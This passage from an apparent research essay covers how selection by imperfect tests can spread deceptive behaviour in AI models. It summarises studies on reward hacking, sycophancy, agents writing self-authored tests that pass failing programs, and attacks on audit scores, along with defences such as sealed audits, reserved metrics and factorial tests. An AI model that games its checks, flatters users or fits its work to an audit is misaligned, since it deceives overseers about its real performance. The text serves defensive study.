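*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies repeated selection by an imperfect test. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a signal, which affects the model's test score, and a true value, which represents its effect on the world. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. In each generation, models with higher scores leave more copies, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the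 score affects copying.

In the simplest version, signals and values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, so the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

Before selection, the share of beliefs that are bad but have positive test signals is 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, about 10% when their correlation is $\rho=0.8$, and zero when the correlation is perfect. Selection with an unrelated test raised this share from 25% to about 35%, because it removed beliefs with negative signals and kept both good and bad beliefs with positive signals.

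Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had high signals and high values, neutral ones were slightly positive on both, and deceptive ones had high signals and negative values. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%. The real increase was smaller than the difference between these figures, because they measure different things. The 10% includes only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value. Some beliefs from the other clusters met that description from the start, particularly neutral ones, whose average value was barely above zero. The published figures don't show how much smaller the real increase was.

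The strength of selection hardly affected where the population ended up. As $\beta$ went from 1 to 15, the final average value in the three-cluster version stayed between −0.05 and −0.08. Stronger selection mostly brought the population to its end point sooner. This is partly a result of the design, because benign and deceptive beliefs had the same average signal, 0.7. Giving a test's score more weight doesn't separate two groups that the test can't tell apart, as in the third column of the first table. The models in this version also only copied their parents, so there were soon no differences left for selection to act on.

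When Eicher let beliefs mutate, stronger selection did raise test scores. The average reached 0.96 at the strongest setting, compared with 0.70 without mutation. True value fell slightly, from −0.06 under weak selection to −0.08 under strong selection. A training pipeline is more like the version with mutation, since every stage brings new candidates. Improving the evaluator's judgment reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when it was the only change. Combining both changes with mutation raised true value and reduced deception without significantly lowering test scores.

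These results come from simulated populations in which beliefs add up independently, their values are mostly fixed, and no model plans anything or knows that it is being tested. They show that deception in Eicher's sense can spread without any intent to deceive, but developers can't use them to estimate how common this is.

### Selection among a model's own answers

One relevant experiment used real language models, although it concerns the selection of training answers, not of finished models. *Consistency training* teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples or wordings, often by having it generate its own training examples. Africa and Mani (2026, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*) trained faults into 108 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, applied seven consistency training methods, and then measured the faults again.

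The effect depended on the fault. With the methods that generate new training answers, reward hacking (earning a good score by cheating on the task) declined in 63% of runs, and a broad tendency towards harmful advice declined in 72%. Sycophancy declined in only 25%, so it usually got worse.

Some of the methods sample $k$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved that this makes the fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and that a larger $k$ makes it worse. Selection reduces the fault if higher-scoring answers are less likely to show it. The same mathematics applies when a developer picks the model with the highest release score.

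For most combinations of method and fault, the fault rate was nearly the same at every score. In one case, the share of answers with reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56% across the score range, so choosing high-scoring answers could have changed it by only a few points. Africa and Mani also varied $k$ from 1 to 16 for reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on a single answer, with no selection, reduced reward hacking about as much as or more than choosing among several. They conclude that the reduction came mainly from the change in training data caused by having the model write its own examples.

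Selection explained little of the reduction in reward hacking, but it probably did contribute to sycophancy. Training on one plain answer per question changed sycophancy by only −0.7 points, while picking the model's most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and having the model revise its answers raised it by 7.8. Sycophancy also rose when an outside reward model chose the answers. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to the scoring and selection steps, although the statistical comparison they highlight is significant for only one method.

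The experiment used artificial faults, and Africa and Mani did not test scheming. A flat relation between score and reward hacking is therefore weak evidence about a model that behaves well in order to pass the tests, because that model's fault would itself raise its score.

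## Limiting and detecting the combined effect

Fresh evaluation questions expose false gains, but not shared bias or changes that are harmful only together. A developer who combines many choices therefore needs several remedies, which vary widely in the resources they require.

| Problem | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| False gains from reused questions | Return only decisions, and demand stronger evidence as the search goes on | Small real improvements go undetected |
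| Agents that fit their work to a test | A hidden audit | Less feedback for the agent, and questions that must stay secret |
| Bias shared by several metrics | A different kind of metric, kept in reserve | The reserve can't help to improve the model |
| Changes that do harm only in combination | Factorial tests and ablations | Extra training runs |
| Unknown selection pressure | A record of every candidate and its score | Very little |

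### An error budget for every possible history

The Ladder limits false gains by limiting what contestants learn from each submission. Sun, Zeng and colleagues apply a stricter version of this idea to AI agents that keep modifying a system and testing it on the same questions. Their procedure, REUSE, comes from Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*

In each round, a language model proposes $K$ candidates using development data separate from the evaluation questions. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same evaluation questions and counts only those that exactly one of them gets right. A candidate that is no better than the current system should win at most half of these on average. Suppose there are 100 such questions and the candidate wins 67. A paired sign test calculates the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least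 67 times in 100 flips, which is about 0.0004. A candidate passes if this probability is below a set limit, and REUSE promotes the passing candidate with the largest gain. The language model learns only which candidate, if any, was promoted.

The limit has to account for the fact that later candidates depend on earlier decisions. For any fixed history of decisions, the proposer would suggest the same candidates whatever the evaluation questions were, so an ordinary sign test is valid for them. Nobody knows in advance which history will occur, so REUSE sets aside part of its error budget for each one. Before round $t$, with $p$ promotions so far, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. Each comparison receives

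$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

These shares add up to at most $\alpha$ over all rounds, histories and candidates. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance of any false promotion in a whole run is at most 5%. Sun and colleagues use half of each share for the sign test and half for a lower limit on the size of the improvement.

The requirements become strict quickly. With eight candidates per round, a candidate must win 67 of 100 disagreements in the first round and 80 in the tenth, after two promotions. If the developer uses development data to pick one candidate before each test, the requirements drop to 63 in the first round and 75 in the tenth.

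This makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose there are 2,000 questions, one candidate per test, and a current system that disagrees with the candidate on 10% of questions. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is about 2.3 points at the first test and 3.8 points at the tenth. With 10,000 questions, these figures fall to 1.0 and 1.7. Sun and colleagues also prove that a related class of rules needs thresholds that rise at a similar rate, so reuse itself requires much of the strictness.

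### Few false promotions, similar final gains

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest from features of the land. They ran the search 30 times with different random seeds. In each run, a language model with 7 billion parameters proposed changes to a small machine-learning program for 200 rounds. They counted a promotion as false if it did not raise accuracy on 50,000 examples that no method had used. The totals over all 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples were as follows:

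| Promotion rule | Promotions | False promotions | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 193 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Split the 5% equally over 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Almost a fifth of the promotions under the simplest rule were false, yet its final gain was as large as REUSE's. The worst of these promotions lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points, and later improvements more than made up for the losses. Preventing false promotions therefore did not produce a better final system here. Preventing them would matter more if a bad change were hard to reverse, or if someone needed to know how much of the progress was real. To help measure real progress, Sun and colleagues also calculate a lower limit on the total gain. It averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 examples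 and 5.3 points with 10,000, where the actual gain was 7.2.

REUSE's advantage over an equal split of the error budget depends heavily on the development data. The proposer improved a draft on 20,000 development examples, and REUSE tested the draft on the evaluation set only when it looked clearly better on those examples, about four times per run. A variant that used the evaluation set in every round made only one promotion per run on average. A developer without a large development set should expect slower progress.

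The guarantee also covers only one metric, and only new questions of the same kind. If the metric favours flattery, a more flattering model can genuinely improve on that metric, and REUSE will promote it. Sun and colleagues leave safety and cost to future work. The guarantee fails if the proposer already knows the evaluation questions, which is a real possibility with public benchmarks.

### Sealed audits

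A sealed audit is an evaluation that an agent can neither read nor change. It is most clearly needed when agents write their own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models write programs to play five Atari games, along with tests to judge those programs. After ten rounds of revision, the programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests in all 35 combinations of model and game, but in 15 of those combinations the program played worse than random.

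SEAL, Guo and colleagues' remedy, runs the old and new programs on hidden games. If the new program is clearly worse, SEAL restores the old program and its tests. It tells the agent only whether it accepted the change. On the game Breakout, all six models tested had better final scores with SEAL than with no protection. Gemini-3-Flash's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the agents also saw the scores on the hidden games, results were the same for one model and worse for the other five. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7, though that model's results varied widely and each average comes from only three runs.

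The benefit probably came mainly from being able to keep a good earlier version of the program, rather than from secrecy. That ability accounted for about four fifths of the improvement in a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to restore the old program, and 15.4 with SEAL.

A sealed audit is still a proxy. In one run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the program's true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates because none came close to the new audit score.

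Small losses can also accumulate, because SEAL allows a slight decline in each round. If it allowed a 5% decline, ten rounds could lower the audit score by 40%. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed early version.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, show why a fixed point of comparison helps. Suppose an agent earns credit whenever its loss on a fixed audit falls, and loses credit whenever it rises. If $L_t$ is the loss after round $t$, the total credit is

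$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(L_{t-1}-L_t)=L_0-L_T.$$

The intermediate values cancel, so an agent that forgets something and relearns it earns no net credit. If the developer counted only the improvements, the agent could repeatedly earn credit for relearning the same thing. A real audit has a limited number of examples, so its scores contain errors. If the error is at most $\Delta$ for every model the agent could produce, the total credit overstates the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, however many rounds there are.

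This bound helps little if the agent can produce a model that fits the audit examples by chance or from memory, because $\Delta$ is then large. Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker who made 8,000 queries to an audit with 200 examples. When the attacker saw exact scores, the false gain exceeded the study's threshold in all 20 runs. It stayed below the threshold in every run when the audit used the Ladder, rounded the scores, released only one score or drew a fresh subset of examples for each query. The first three defenses eliminated the false gain, while fresh subsets only reduced it from 3.24 to 1.37 on the loss scale. No attack succeeded when the audit had at least 3,200 examples.

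### Metrics kept in reserve

A sealed audit doesn't help if it has the same bias as the metric used to select candidates. To address this, developers can use some metrics for training, others for selection, and keep the rest in reserve, where they don't influence any decisions. As with release tests, a metric loses some of its value as evidence when developers select by it, and more when they train on it. A reserved metric therefore gives the least distorted measurement, but developers can't use it to improve the model.

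A test that capable models could fake may be most useful early in training, while one that remains hard to fake is better kept in the reserve. Keeping a test in reserve takes restraint, because a developer who retrains the model over a bad result has already let the reserve influence a choice. Long projects therefore need several reserves or a supply of new ones.

The reserve also has to measure something different from the proxy. In *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered yes-or-no legal questions and earned reward for citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not it was right. During training, a diagnostic score based on the same three features rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. By the end, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the diagnostic could no longer separate good answers from bad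 ones.

A simple independent check, the share of responses that contained a properly formatted answer, would have caught the problem. That share fell from 90% to 11%, possibly because the responses had grown so long that they hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. But independence alone isn't enough. Sahoo and Shenk also checked whether citations had a plausible format, and all 12 case names they extracted passed, but this check couldn't show whether the cases exist. The experiment used one model and one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

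### Laboratory practice in 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separates these roles unusually clearly. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged general ability were disqualified.

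Scores on a hidden benchmark then determined which of the leading methods went on to further tests. These tests included Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Petri's results were not used to select methods. For all ten faults, the method that led on the agents' benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The methods chosen for further testing also did better on Petri in almost every comparison. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is good evidence for using several different ones.

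In separate runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri could not provide an independent check on those models.

Critics argue that commercial releases keep the roles less separate. The blogger nostalgebraist objects that Anthropic, according to the system card it published with Claude 4, ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. If training continues until most evaluations pass, the released model will pass them by construction, so passing is weaker evidence of good behaviour. The stopping rule is nostalgebraist's inference and does not appear in the card. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a different concern, that the judges in the alignment assessment were very similar AI models, which may well share errors.

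The *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) confirms that Anthropic continued to avoid training on one important signal, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer). This gives the model less incentive to make its reasoning look good, although training on the final answers could still affect the reasoning.

### Testing changes in combination

Interactions require a different approach, because even a perfect metric can't measure the effect of a combination that nobody has tried. Ten optional changes to a training recipe have 1,024 combinations, but testing 32 well-chosen ones can provide much of the information. In a *fractional factorial design*, each change is present in half of the runs and absent from the other half. The developer estimates the change's effect from the difference between the two halves' average results.

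In the earlier example, changes A and B each gained 1 point alone but lost 2 points together. A gains 1 point without B and loses 3 points with it, so its average effect is −1, and the same is true of B. A factorial design would therefore show that both changes are harmful on average, even though each looked beneficial when tested separately. It also uses all 32 runs for every estimate, which reduces the random error to a quarter of that from comparing one run with a change to one run without it.

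A suitable design with 32 runs includes each pair of changes in eight runs and each set of three in four runs. Tests of single changes and pairs would miss a fault that requires three particular changes, but the fault would appear in the four runs that include all three unless another change hid it.

The design is much worse at identifying which pair of changes is responsible. With 32 runs, a developer can make 31 independent comparisons. Estimating the effects of the ten individual changes uses ten of them, which leaves 21 for the 45 pairs, so the design can't separate some pairs' effects from each other.

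For example, a developer can test four changes, A, B, C and D, in eight runs by using only combinations with an even number of changes. In these runs, A and B are both present or both absent exactly when the same is true of C and D. If the runs where this happens score unusually badly, the cause could be an interaction between A and B or one between C and D. The developer would need another run, such as one with A alone, to tell which. For ten changes, a standard design that distinguishes the interactions between all pairs takes 128 runs.

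Few developers could afford even 32 full-size pretraining runs. They could test data mixtures on small models, but the interactions might differ in large ones. Changes late in the pipeline are cheaper to test because all the runs can start from the same pretrained model. In either case, developers have to score the models on traits such as honesty as well as on the main benchmark, or they will miss the most worrying interactions.

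### Removing one change from the finished model

If the finished model has a fault, a *leave-one-out ablation* finds the cause more directly. The developer leaves out one change at a time, so ten changes take ten runs. In the example with A and B, removing either change would raise the score from −2 to +1, which shows that the damage requires both.

Ablations could also distinguish the two explanations for GPT-4o's flattery. In the earlier calculation, three new reward signals together made the model agree with 40% of false claims. If they contributed equally, removing any one of them would lower the rate to 8.4%. If the thumbs reward caused the entire increase, removing it would lower the rate to 0.2%, and removing either of the others would leave it at 40%.

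Removing one change at a time can miss the causes of a fault that either of two changes would produce alone. The fault remains after each removal, so both changes look harmless. Removing changes in groups can reveal such causes. Chance differences between training runs can also hide a small effect, so important ablations need more than one random seed. If a stage normally includes selecting the best of several checkpoints, the ablation should repeat that selection, because a change may affect which checkpoint is selected.

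### A record of the choices

A developer can keep a record of selection with almost no effort. For each stage, it should list the number of candidates, all their scores, the evaluation data and the feedback that influenced the next candidates. Someone with this record, unlike someone with only the winning score, can work out how many bits the evaluation data revealed, and therefore the most that reusing the data could have inflated the final score.

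Keeping the losing candidates' scores helps avoid Berkson's paradox, and a list of failed release tests shows how many attempts came before a pass.

Automated research makes such records more important and easier to keep. In the fellowship project, each agent had to describe its method before training, and the system froze the description before anyone saw a result. An evaluator scored only code that a monitor had approved. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could therefore report that each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and that its score was biased upwards. If all 150 had been equally good, with independent errors, the winner's score would have been about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

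### OpenAI's changes after GPT-4o

In May 2025, after withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI announced changes to its release process. Staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and could block the launch over qualitative concerns, even if the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations and publish known limitations with each update. For some releases, volunteers would try the model first in an "alpha" phase.

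Giving testers more influence is a sensible response to shared bias, because experienced testers are less likely to reward flattery than users clicking a thumbs-up button. However, their judgments are harder to standardise, and they may sometimes block a good model. The alpha phase may help less, because volunteers can enjoy flattery as much as the users in an A/B test did. Its value therefore depends on what OpenAI asks them.

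The announced changes do not include ablations or factorial tests, even though OpenAI suspected the fault came from combining changes it had tested separately. The new sycophancy evaluations test for a known fault and could not have caught the goblins that began to spread later that year. Developers could check every new reward with the kind of comparison that exposed the goblin reward, but they would first need to guess which words or habits to look for.
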